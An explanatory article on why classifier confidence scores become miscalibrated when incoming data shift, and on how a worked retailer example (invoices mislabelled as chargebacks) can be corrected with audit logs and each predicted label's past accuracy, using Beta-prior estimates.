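# Correcting a classifier's confidence with each label's past accuracy when the data have changed

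## What a confidence score is for, and what it means for it to be calibrated

A classifier is a program that assigns each item one of a fixed set of labels. It might sort emails into spam and not spam, job descriptions into occupations, or scanned pages into types of document. Along with the label, most classifiers return a number between 0 and 1, the confidence, which should be the probability that the label is right. Organisations accept labels whose confidence is above some cutoff and have a person check the rest. This saves a great deal of labour as long as high-confidence labels are likely to be right, but that can stop being true when the incoming items change. One simple correction combines the confidence with how often the classifier's past predictions of the same label have proved correct.

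### One document, from scores to a decision

Suppose an online retailer runs every incoming accounting document through a classifier. Each month the classifier labels about 4,000 documents "invoice" (a supplier's request for payment) and 200 "chargeback" (a notice that a bank has reversed a card payment because the customer disputed it). A few get other labels, such as "credit note". The retailer accepts any label with a confidence of 0.90 or more and sends the rest to a clerk. This cutoff is the review threshold, and where to set it depends on staffing and on what a mistake costs.

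A chargeback notice arrives. The classifier computes one score per label, and a higher score means a better fit, though the scores have no fixed scale and can be negative. Say they come out at 5.0 for chargeback, 1.2 for invoice and 0.2 for credit note. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of label $i$, and the sum runs over all the labels. The three exponentials are 148.4, 3.3 and 1.2, and dividing each by their total gives 0.970, 0.022 and 0.008. The predicted label is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the raw confidence, $c$. The prediction is "chargeback" with $c = 0.97$, so the retailer accepts it without anyone reading the notice. If the chargeback score had been 3.0 instead of 5.0, $c$ would have been 0.82 and the notice would have gone to the clerk.

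Real systems work in much the same way. *torchTextClassifiers* (Couralet and Tayebjee, 2025) presents software used at INSEE, France's national statistics institute, that applies softmax to the scores for some 750 business-activity codes. Human annotators step in when the model is not confident. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses a model to code reports of workplace injuries, and assigns the model's code if the confidence exceeds a preset threshold. BLS assigned 26% of occupation codes this way in survey year 2014 and 89% in 2023, according to its *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

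Softmax assigns each label a score, and the scores always add up to 1, even for a document that fits none of the labels. The scores have the form of probabilities, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that 97 of every 100 answers scored 0.97 are right.

### Calibration needs a population

When they are right that often, the classifier is calibrated. The definition covers every level of confidence:

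$$P(\text{the prediction is correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

A classifier is overconfident at a given confidence level if its accuracy there is lower than its confidence, and underconfident if its accuracy is higher. The same classifier can be overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others. A single document can't show either, because its label is just right or wrong. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stresses that one can measure calibration only over a whole dataset.

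Whether a classifier is calibrated depends on the dataset. The probability in the definition is a frequency in some population of items, so calibration is a property of the classifier and that population together, as *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) points out. A classifier that is calibrated on its training data can therefore be miscalibrated on the data it is later used on.

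Suppose that in March the retailer's classifier has an average confidence of 0.95 on both labels, and that 3,800 of the 4,000 invoice predictions and 190 of the 200 chargeback predictions are right. Confidence and accuracy agree, at least on average. In April the company that processes the retailer's card payments starts to bill a fee for each dispute it handles. The company's invoices now repeat the word "chargeback", and 40 of April's 200 chargeback predictions are really these invoices. If the other 160 are right at the old rate, 152 of the 200 are correct, or 76%, while the average confidence is still 0.95. The classifier has not changed. Accuracy over all 4,200 predictions has only fallen from 95.0% to 94.1%, so the problem is easy to miss in the overall figure.

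Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a 2019 test in which Ovadia and colleagues degraded test images in five steps of severity. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew as the images got worse, for several methods of estimating uncertainty. The same problem may also affect occupation coding, which turns free-text job descriptions into standard codes. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tools reach 46% to 79% accuracy on held-out parts of their own data, but 17% to 26% on data from elsewhere. These figures measure only accuracy, but the tools could have stayed calibrated only if their average confidence had fallen as much as their accuracy. Calibration matters here because automatically accepting codes above 95% confidence cuts the estimated coding workload by 19.7% to 55.7%.

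### Two measures, on ten predictions

Suppose a clerk checks ten of the retailer's predictions, with these results:

| Document | Predicted label | Raw confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoice | 0.99 | yes | 0.0001 |
| 2 | invoice | 0.98 | yes | 0.0004 |
| 3 | chargeback | 0.97 | no | 0.9409 |
| 4 | invoice | 0.96 | yes | 0.0016 |
| 5 | invoice | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
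| 6 | invoice | 0.88 | yes | 0.0144 |
| 7 | chargeback | 0.86 | yes | 0.0196 |
| 8 | invoice | 0.84 | yes | 0.0256 |
| 9 | invoice | 0.66 | yes | 0.1156 |
| 10 | invoice | 0.64 | no | 0.4096 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) puts predictions of similar confidence into bins, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

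$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

With bins 0.1 wide, the top bin holds documents 1 to 5. Their average confidence is 0.97 and their accuracy is 0.80, a gap of 0.17. Documents 6 to 8 have an average confidence of 0.86 and are all classified correctly, a gap of 0.14 in the other direction. The last two average 0.65, and one is classified correctly, a gap of 0.15. So the ECE is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.157.

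That figure depends on the bins. With bins 0.2 wide, documents 1 to 8 share a bin, the overconfidence of the first five partly cancels the underconfidence of the next three, and the ECE drops to 0.073. No one has established a correct bin width. Valdenegro-Toro mentions a rule of thumb that the number of bins should be about the square root of the number of predictions. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, adds that modern models put most of their predictions into the last few bins, which then get nearly all the weight in the ECE.

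The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome $y_i$, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

The last column of the table adds up to 1.5303, so the Brier score is 0.153, and lower is better. Document 3, wrong at 0.97, accounts for more than 60% of it. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score does not normally reach zero under perfect calibration, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes. A calibrated answer at confidence $p$ is right with probability $p$, so its expected squared error is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, or 0.09 at a confidence of 0.90. The score is useful because its expected value is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability of being correct, a property that *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states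 for binary outcomes like these.

### Right on average, and no use for sorting

Eight of the ten answers are correct, so giving every document a confidence of 0.80 produces a perfect ECE. All ten land in one bin, accuracy equals confidence, and the ECE is zero. This doesn't help the retailer, because every document is now below the threshold and the clerk can't use the confidences to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. The Brier score is 0.160, slightly worse than the 0.153 of the original confidences, because, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains, it penalises poor separation of right from wrong answers as well as miscalibration.

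The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has eight correct answers and two wrong ones, which gives 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Only documents 1 and 2 have higher confidence than the wrong answer at 0.97, but all eight correct answers have higher confidence than the wrong answer at 0.64. The AUROC is therefore 10/16, or 0.625. A constant confidence would score 0.5, and a perfect ordering would score 1.

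For the decision to accept or review, it's the ordering that counts. At a threshold of 0.90 the retailer accepts five documents, one of them wrong, and the clerk reads five, four of them needlessly. Low figures of this kind are not peculiar to an invented table. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, had vision-language models, which take in a page image and answer in text, extract fields such as amounts and dates from invoices and order forms. The confidence the models gave in their own answers, and their agreement with themselves over repeated attempts, separated correct from incorrect fields with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.74. With errors among accepted fields held to 10%, these signals would have cleared between 0.1% and 7.0% of the fields. (These are not softmax probabilities, so the numbers don't carry over directly to a classifier like the retailer's.)

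Good calibration and good sorting don't reliably go together in language models. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low and sometimes close to zero. Improving calibration doesn't necessarily improve sorting either. The usual corrections map each confidence to a new one and keep the order, so document 3 never drops below document 4. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) points out that no correction of this sort can add an ability to discriminate that the model lacks. To change the order, a correction has to use something besides the confidence, such as the predicted label.

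### Three ways the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was built on and the data it now receives. If $x$ is an item and $y$ is its true label, their joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)P(x) = P(x \mid y)P(y)$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which factor changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes while the right label for any given input stays the same. Something similar happened to French business registration when a single online portal replaced paper-based offices. INSEE's *Classification of business activities by machine learning* (2026) contrasts a typical old description, "BAKERY", with a new one, a long, misspelt sentence about emptying bins and mopping offices. The share of registrations that INSEE could code automatically fell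 to 30%. The payment processor's new invoices are also a covariate shift, because they are still invoices but of a kind new to the classifier.

Label shift is a change in how common each true label is, while the items within each label look the same as before. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, give the example of a diagnostic model that moves to a hospital where the same diseases occur at different rates. Bayes' rule gives the effect on confidence. Suppose the retailer's classifier gives a document 0.92 for invoice and 0.08 for chargeback, odds of 11.5 to 1, and those odds were accurate before the shift. If chargebacks become three times as common relative to invoices, the odds fall to 3.8 to 1 and the true probability of invoice falls to 0.79. The classifier still returns 0.92, which is high enough for the label to be accepted.

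In the remaining case, concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change. When France revised its occupational classification in 2020, Leroy, Malherbe and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning for coding occupations in the Census*, had to plan for 316 detailed occupation classes instead of 486, so the same job title could now need a different code. Concept shift is hard to detect from the inputs because they don't change. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, tested a shift detector by scrambling the correct labels of test batches and leaving the inputs alone. Accuracy collapsed, but the detector reacted no more than it did without a shift. When label frequencies changed instead, accuracy suffered little, but the detector often reported a shift. Monitoring the inputs is therefore a poor way to tell whether the answers are still right, so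 someone has to check the answers themselves.

### Wrong at 0.97

Under the retailer's rule, though, nobody checks the high-confidence answers, which matter most here. *From Accuracy to Trust* (Tayebjee, 2026), a talk on occupation coding at INSEE, compares two mistakes. One model predicts "nurse" at 0.52 for a midwife. A threshold of 0.7 sends that record to a person, who corrects it. Another model predicts "software developer" at 0.97 for a data entry clerk, and the code goes straight into the employment statistics. Tayebjee writes of this second mistake, "No threshold catches this." At 94.8% accuracy and 100,000 records a year, there would be 5,200 wrong codes, and the overall accuracy doesn't show how many of them were predicted with high confidence.

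A threshold of 0.98 would catch it, but in the table above that threshold would leave the retailer with two accepted documents out of ten, which amounts to giving up on automation rather than finding errors. Repeating the query doesn't help much either. Jin and colleagues queried each document five times and found that many errors were systematic, with the same wrong value coming back every time. *Breaking the HISCO Barrier* (2024) gives a similar warning about *OccCANINE*, a tool for coding historical occupations. Where poor performance is systematic, a threshold can help, but it does not change what the model has learned.

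So when the payment processor's next fee invoice reaches the retailer, it may well get the same scores as the genuine chargeback notice (5.0, 1.2 and 0.2). The classifier then labels it "chargeback" with confidence 0.97, the document goes to the disputes team, and the bill goes unpaid. The retailer can't tell the two documents apart by their confidence, or by April's results for each label, because both are labeled "chargeback". But if someone had checked a sample of April's 200 chargeback predictions, the retailer would know that only about three in four were right, which is reason enough to have a person read both documents.

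## Why classifiers repeat the same mistake with high confidence

A trained classifier is a fixed function from documents to scores. The payment processor fills in the same template every month, so its fee invoices have nearly the same wording and get nearly the same scores. The classifier therefore mislabels one after another as "chargeback", with a confidence of about 0.97. This high confidence comes partly from the classifier's training.

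### Training keeps widening the gap

Most neural classifiers learn by minimising log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With two labels, this probability depends only on the gap $g$ between the correct label's score and the other one:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p = \log(1+e^{-g})$$

Any gap above zero gives the right answer, but a larger gap gives a smaller loss. A gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.953 and a loss of 0.049, while a gap of 6 gives a probability of 0.998 and a loss of 0.0025, about twenty times smaller. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart. This doesn't require any new information about the documents, because doubling the weights in the network's last layer doubles every score and therefore the gap.

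Mistakes on the training data would keep the gaps from growing too large. Suppose 100 training documents all have gaps of the same size, 95 in favour of the right label and 5 in favour of the wrong one. The total loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94, which is a confidence of 0.95, the same as the accuracy. At a gap of 6, which is a confidence of 0.998, the loss would be about 50% higher because the five mistakes add so much to it. But a large network can get all 100 documents right, and then every increase in the gap lowers the loss. If the same network gets 95 of 100 new documents right, nothing in its training stops it from giving all 100 a confidence of 0.998.

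In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave this explanation for the overconfidence of the modern networks of the time. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% but its log loss on those images rose, so its calibration was getting worse. Its ECE was 12.7%, against 4.9% for a much smaller network of an older design. ECE was also higher in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown causes.

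### Temperature scaling

If the scores are too far apart, one can shrink them. Temperature scaling, the remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended, divides every score by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it. With $T = 2$, the chargeback notice's scores of 5.0, 1.2 and 0.2 become 2.5, 0.6 and 0.1, and its confidence drops from 0.97 to 0.81. One chooses $T$ by finding the value with the lowest log loss on a set of checked items that were not used in training. This takes a fraction of a second. The predicted labels don't change, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves the largest one largest.

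This simple method works well. It cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 12.7% to 1.0%, and it cut a text classifier's ECE from 8.0% to 4.1% on 20 News, a collection of news articles in 20 categories. But Guo and colleagues assume that the checked items and the later ones come from the same distribution, which isn't true for the retailer.

### Softmax compares only the known labels

The softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. If we subtract 10 from each of the notice's scores, they become −5.0, −8.8 and −9.8, but the confidence is still 0.97 because every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels. So a document that fits "chargeback" badly, and the other labels even worse, can get the same confidence as one that fits it well. The confidence depends on how much better one known label fits than the others, and there is no label for "unlike anything in the training data".

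*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested networks trained to read handwritten digits on Not-MNIST, a set of images of letters, so every answer they could give was wrong. Most of the methods compared still gave high-confidence answers.

For one family of networks, high confidence on unfamiliar inputs is a theorem. In a ReLU network, each internal unit passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, follow an input $x$ outwards by multiplying it by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some distance it never leaves its region again, and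 from there on the gap between labels $k$ and $j$ is

$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the region's coefficients and constant for label $k$. The constants soon stop mattering. If the gap is 3 at some distant point, it's about 6 at twice the distance, and the confidence goes from 0.953 to 0.998. Further out it gets as close to 1 as one likes. Dividing by a fixed temperature only means that one has to go further to reach the same confidence.

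The theorem requires that no two labels have identical coefficients in the same region. Such a match would be very unusual in a trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, but the inputs must be able to grow without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, or document classifiers that use word frequencies, which are also bounded. It is more relevant to raw numerical inputs, such as amounts of money.

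In a radial basis function network, by contrast, the scores depend on the distance to the training examples and fade to zero far from them, so all the labels get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to give equal probabilities on noise images, and this lowered the networks' confidence on unrelated photographs too.

### A clue that stops working

The fee invoice, however, is close to the training data. It's an ordinary business document full of familiar words, and one of those words causes the mistake. Until April, "chargeback" was an excellent clue to the label "chargeback", so training gave it a large weight. The word no longer separates chargeback documents from invoices, but its weight hasn't changed. Suppose each mention adds 1.5 to the gap between the scores for "chargeback" and "invoice", and the invoice layout subtracts 2.2. A fee invoice with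 four mentions has a gap of 6.0 − 2.2 = 3.8, the same as between the notice's scores of 5.0 and 1.2. With six mentions the gap is 6.8, and the confidence, counting only these two labels, is 0.999. So the classifier becomes more confident in its mistake as the processor bills for more disputes.

Machine-learning researchers call such a clue a shortcut. In images, fine texture is often a shortcut, according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*. Their training method filters fine detail out of some of the training images, much as strong JPEG compression does, and also blocks changes to the network that would worsen its calibration on ordinary images. On corrupted photographs in ten classes, adding the filter to the rest of the method cut ECE from 18.6% to 6.8%, while accuracy hardly changed (74.4%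 and 75.2%). On the 100-class version, ECE fell from 27.5% to 10.5%. Fine detail had apparently been adding a lot of confidence and very little accuracy, which fits the shortcut explanation. However, filtering some of the images may also help just by making the training data more varied.

Not every change in the inputs does damage. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, work out exactly when calibration survives a covariate shift. Applied to the confidence of the predicted label, their condition is that for every confidence level $p$,

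$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[P(\text{correct} \mid x) \,\big|\, c = p\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[P(\text{correct} \mid x) \,\big|\, c = p\big]$$

For the calibration to hold, the labels of new items given a certain confidence must be right as often, on average, as those of past items given the same confidence. The new items needn't resemble the old ones. If a new supplier's invoices get a confidence of 0.95 and their labels are right 95% of the time, the retailer's calibration is as good as before. The condition failed in April because the fee invoices got the same high confidence as the other chargeback predictions, but their labels were wrong. Checking the condition requires knowing how often the new labels are right, which can't be worked out from the confidences alone.

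### Temperatures fitted before and after a shift

Ovadia and colleagues also tested temperature scaling on the degraded images described earlier, with the temperature fitted on normal images. ECE stayed low under mild distortion but rose considerably as the distortion got stronger. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, did better on the distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

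Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much starker case in *Reconstruction Fidelity and Confidence Reliability in Overlapped Radiation-Detector Pulse Analysis*. They used a network that decides whether a radiation-detector signal contains one pulse or two overlapping ones. It was right on 99.1% of clean signals. When they added random noise, shifted the signal's baseline, or did both, in five combinations, its accuracy fell to 60.7%. Guessing would give 50% on this test set.

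| Temperature | Accuracy under shift | ECE under shift | Log loss under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.370 | 4.54 |
| Fitted on clean signals | 60.7% | 0.370 | 4.67 |
| Fitted on shifted signals | 60.7% | 0.114 | 0.64 |

The temperature fitted on clean signals was 0.97, which made the network slightly more confident and did not help under the shift. The other temperature was fitted on only one of the five combinations but reduced ECE in all five.

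The drop to 0.114 is less of a rescue than it looks. With two labels, a classifier that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have an ECE of 0.107 here (the difference between 0.607 and 0.5) and a log loss of 0.69. So the recalibrated confidences are barely more informative than a shrug. They are more honest than before, and for a system that accepts high-confidence answers that is worth having, but they hardly help to find the errors. The review threshold shows the same problem. When Hong and colleagues combined moderate noise with a moderate baseline shift, 44.0% of all answers were wrong, and so were 43.6% of the answers with an uncorrected confidence of 0.85 or more. On clean signals the second figure was 0.5%. The threshold had stopped doing anything. (These were artificial disturbances, and a real detector may drift in other ways.)

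### Real image shifts, and what robustness costs

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied shifts that occur in practice. Their eight tasks include mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining, retina photographs from different places and equipment, and camera-trap photographs of wild animals at new locations. They trained 420 models and compared five training methods and ten corrections applied after training.

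The best of the training methods combined label smoothing, which sets the correct label's target slightly below 1, with entropy regularisation, which penalises very uneven probabilities. Both counteract the ever-widening gap. When no later correction was applied, the combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and it halved ECE on two tasks. Neither method did this consistently on its own.

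For corrections applied after training, the choice of formula mattered less than the data used to fit it. The best results came from adding unrelated photographs of textures to the checked images, about one for every ten. With these added, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifts in the data. Ensembles also improved calibration, but adding the texture photographs often made their calibration worse, and it was better to calibrate each network in the usual way before averaging.

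Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on unshifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on five of the eight tasks, most clearly with the corrections that used texture images. This matters for the retailer because most of its documents are still ordinary invoices, for which a confidence of 0.95 is right. A correction that lowers the classifier's confidence on every document would send many of these invoices to the clerk.

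### New kinds of item under an old label

The experiment closest to the retailer's problem concerns new subtypes. The fee invoice is a new kind of invoice, and its correct label, "invoice", has existed all along. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, recreated this situation with pictures. They trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", from some subtypes of each category, and then tested them on subtypes that had been absent from the training. They used five network designs and five sets of images. The largest has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 new ones for testing. A standard 50-layer network produced these results on it:

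| | Familiar subtypes | New subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 60.7% |
| Average confidence | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| ECE | 2.5% | 21.7% |

Accuracy fell by 30 points and confidence by 11. The pattern was the same for every design and every image set, though accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs with thousands of species in training. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC for this fell from 0.93 to 0.78.

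Falling accuracy doesn't by itself explain the overconfidence. Su and colleagues blurred or otherwise degraded images of familiar subtypes until accuracy had fallen as much as it did on the new subtypes. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the degraded images, but by only 9.9 points on the clear images of new subtypes. A fee invoice is like a clear image of a new subtype.

The effect varied widely between categories. Accuracy on "big cat", which had three subtypes in training, fell from 96% to 5%, while accuracy on "dog", which had 117, fell only from 99% to 96%. Categories with few subtypes were generally the most overconfident. To test whether variety was the cause, Su and colleagues kept the number of training images per category fixed and raised the number of subtypes from one to four. The difference in ECE between new and familiar subtypes shrank from 31 to 23 points. These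 figures group images by their true category, but when the network misclassifies a big cat, the predictions of the label it wrongly assigns become less reliable. In the same way, the fee invoices make "chargeback" predictions less accurate but don't affect the accuracy of "invoice" predictions.

A temperature fitted on familiar subtypes lowered the ECE on new ones only from 21.7% to 17.8%. As a diagnostic, Su and colleagues also fitted a temperature on the new subtypes, using their correct labels. Across the image sets, this temperature was about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the one fitted on familiar subtypes, and it lowered the ECE on new subtypes to between 2% and 5%. But it made the classifier underconfident on familiar subtypes, raising the ECE there to about 10%. The same trade-off appeared with the real image shifts, and these results suggest it arises because the two populations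 need different temperatures. Using separate temperatures, which a later section compares with the blend, requires knowing which group each item belongs to.

The new subtypes were hard to detect. A confidence cutoff that flagged 5% of the familiar images flagged only 12% to 16% of the new ones on the three larger ImageNet-based sets, and 6% on iNaturalist. A measure that keeps the overall level of the class scores, which softmax discards, did no better. A third method, which measured how far an image lay from the familiar ones in the network's internal representation, did slightly worse than chance. Su and colleagues explain that a network trained only on broad categories pulls all the subtypes of a category together, so a new subtype already looks like the old ones by the time the network computes a confidence.

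### When newer models are better calibrated

A newer design alone doesn't solve the problem. The vision transformer was one of the two most modern designs in the subtype experiment, yet when trained from scratch it had the highest ECE on new subtypes on all three ImageNet-based sets.

Pretraining helps more. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of data, were better calibrated both with and without a shift, whichever correction they used. After checking whether size explained the difference, they attributed it to the pretraining. Su and colleagues saw a smaller benefit when they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ECE on new subtypes rose by 12.8 points instead of 19.2, which still leaves considerable overconfidence.

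Pretraining seems to help more with some shifts than others. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained transformers with ordinary log loss. On the corrupted ten-class photographs, the transformers had an ECE between 5% and 8%, compared with 24% for an older design trained from scratch. On tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, they had an ECE of 16% to 18%, compared with 12% for the same older design, which was also pretrained this time. One possible reason is that pretraining on everyday photographs covers blur and bad lighting much better than it covers another laboratory's stains.

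All these results on shifted data come from images or detector signals. Su and colleagues leave open whether language models and models of tabular data are as overconfident about new subtypes. If the retailer switches to a pretrained document classifier, it can reasonably hope for lower confidence on the fee invoices, but it will have to check some of the "chargeback" predictions to be sure.

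## Recording how often each predicted label is right

The retailer's clerk already corrects wrong labels among the low-confidence documents, but a correction fixes one document and leaves no trace of how often that label goes wrong. To measure label accuracy, the retailer needs a log with a row for every prediction, including the ones nobody checks. It also needs verdicts on some high-confidence answers. Suppose that in May it starts a random audit, which draws 40 of the month's 200 chargeback predictions and 400 of the 4,000 invoice predictions by chance, whatever their confidence. Three rows of the log might look like this:

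| Date | Model version | Predicted label | Raw confidence | Reason for check | Chance of check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 2.1 | chargeback | 0.97 | random audit | 0.20 | wrong: invoice |
| 4 May | 2.1 | chargeback | 0.82 | low confidence | 1.00 | right |
| 5 May | 2.1 | invoice | 0.98 | none | 0.10 | none |

The model version matters because a retrained classifier makes different mistakes, so the retailer has to start a new count. The date lets the retailer drop old records later. The verdict includes the correct label, which shows which labels the classifier confuses with each other, though clerks make mistakes too. The unchecked rows show how many predictions each checked one represents.

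An evaluator can easily leave out why an item was checked and how likely it was to be checked, and nobody can reconstruct either afterwards. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this information is useful. If the evaluator sets every item's chance of being checked in advance, keeps it above zero, and then draws at random, the estimate of accuracy is unbiased. This holds even if the evaluator also uses a model to guess the verdicts on unchecked items and the model guesses badly.

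*Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes a commercial AWS service that sends people low-confidence predictions or random samples to review. For forms, customers can set a percentage of them to send to a person regardless of confidence, to audit the model. Amazon closed the service to new customers in July 2026.

### Why the count goes by predicted label

Label accuracy is precision, which for chargebacks is the share of chargeback predictions that are right. Recall is the share of real chargebacks that the classifier labels as chargebacks. Precision applies to the retailer's decision because the retailer knows only the predicted label when a new document arrives.

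Precision and recall can move differently. Suppose March brought 200 real chargebacks, of which the classifier found 190, and April brought 160, of which it found 152. Recall is 95% in both months, but precision fell from 95% to 76% once the 40 fee invoices arrived. Those 40 invoices lower the recall of "invoice" by only about one percentage point, since there are nearly 4,000 other invoices, so a retailer that logged recall would hardly have noticed the change.

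Precision doesn't account for items that should have got the label but didn't. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) looks at job postings that an AI system had labelled as remote. About 95% of the flagged postings deserved the label, but a regression that relied on it gave a coefficient nearly 40% too low, because some of the unflagged postings were also for remote jobs. For the retailer, a missed chargeback is a wrong "invoice" prediction, so it lowers the precision of "invoice", but it is very hard to find. In April there were 8 missed chargebacks among 4,000 invoice predictions, and in most months an audit of 400 would find one or none.

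### Estimating accuracy from few checks

In the May audit, 24 of the 40 chargeback predictions are right, a share of 0.60, and 388 of the 400 invoice predictions are right, a share of 0.97. The chargeback share is rather uncertain because it is based on only 40 checks. A share based on 5 checks would be nearly useless, since 5 right out of 5 doesn't show that a label is always right. The usual remedy is to start from a reasonable guess and adjust it using the checks.

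Let $a$ be the true label accuracy, $n$ the number of checks and $s$ the number of correct predictions among them. For a given $a$, the probability of the results is proportional to $a^s(1-a)^{n-s}$. The guess takes the form of a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its height at $a$ is proportional to

$$a^{\kappa m - 1}(1-a)^{\kappa(1-m)-1}$$

where $m$ is the classifier's accuracy over all labels and $\kappa$ (kappa) sets how firmly the guess holds. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which means adding the exponents:

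$$a^{\kappa m + s - 1}(1-a)^{\kappa(1-m) + n - s - 1}$$

This is another Beta distribution, and its mean is the estimate:

$$\hat a = \frac{s + \kappa m}{n + \kappa} = \frac{\text{correct} + \kappa \times \text{overall accuracy}}{\text{checked} + \kappa}$$

So the guess works exactly like $\kappa$ imaginary earlier checks, of which a share $m$ came out right. Say the retailer takes $\kappa = 20$ and $m = 0.90$, the overall accuracy from the test it ran before buying the classifier. That adds 20 imaginary checks with 18 right. For "chargeback" the estimate is (24 + 18)/(40 + 20) = 0.70, and for "invoice" it is (388 + 18)/(400 + 20) = 0.967. (With March's overall accuracy of 0.95 the estimates would be 0.72 and 0.97, so the choice of $m$ makes little difference here.)

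The same distribution gives an uncertainty interval. Its middle 95% runs from 0.58 to 0.81 for "chargeback" and from 0.95 to 0.98 for "invoice". The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that doesn't use the imaginary checks, is 0.45 to 0.74 for "chargeback" and 0.95 to 0.98 for "invoice". The average raw confidence for "chargeback" is 0.95, far above both of that label's intervals.

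The textbook interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is a poor choice for small audits. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known accuracies. At 100 checks, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For 5 right out of 5, the textbook interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.57 to 1. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval or one from the Beta distribution, for which it uses a uniform starting guess ($\kappa = 2$, $m = 0.5$).

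None of these intervals applies to next month's predictions. Most of the 16 wrong chargeback predictions come from one company's template, so the label's accuracy in June depends on how many bills that company sends.

### How many imaginary checks?

For "invoice" the choice of $\kappa$ hardly matters, but for "chargeback" it matters a lot:

| κ | Typical spread between labels that it assumes | Chargeback (24 of 40) | Invoice (388 of 400) |
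|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.969 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.967 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.956 |

The second column helps in choosing $\kappa$. It gives the standard deviation of the starting distribution, $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(\kappa+1)}$. Setting $\kappa = 20$ assumes that most labels have an accuracy within about 7 points of 0.90. The chargeback audit came out 30 points below that, so 20 looks too high for this retailer. The error is also dangerous, because it raises the estimated accuracy of the one label that is performing poorly. But if $\kappa$ is very small, two or three unlucky checks can make the estimate for a rare label far too low.

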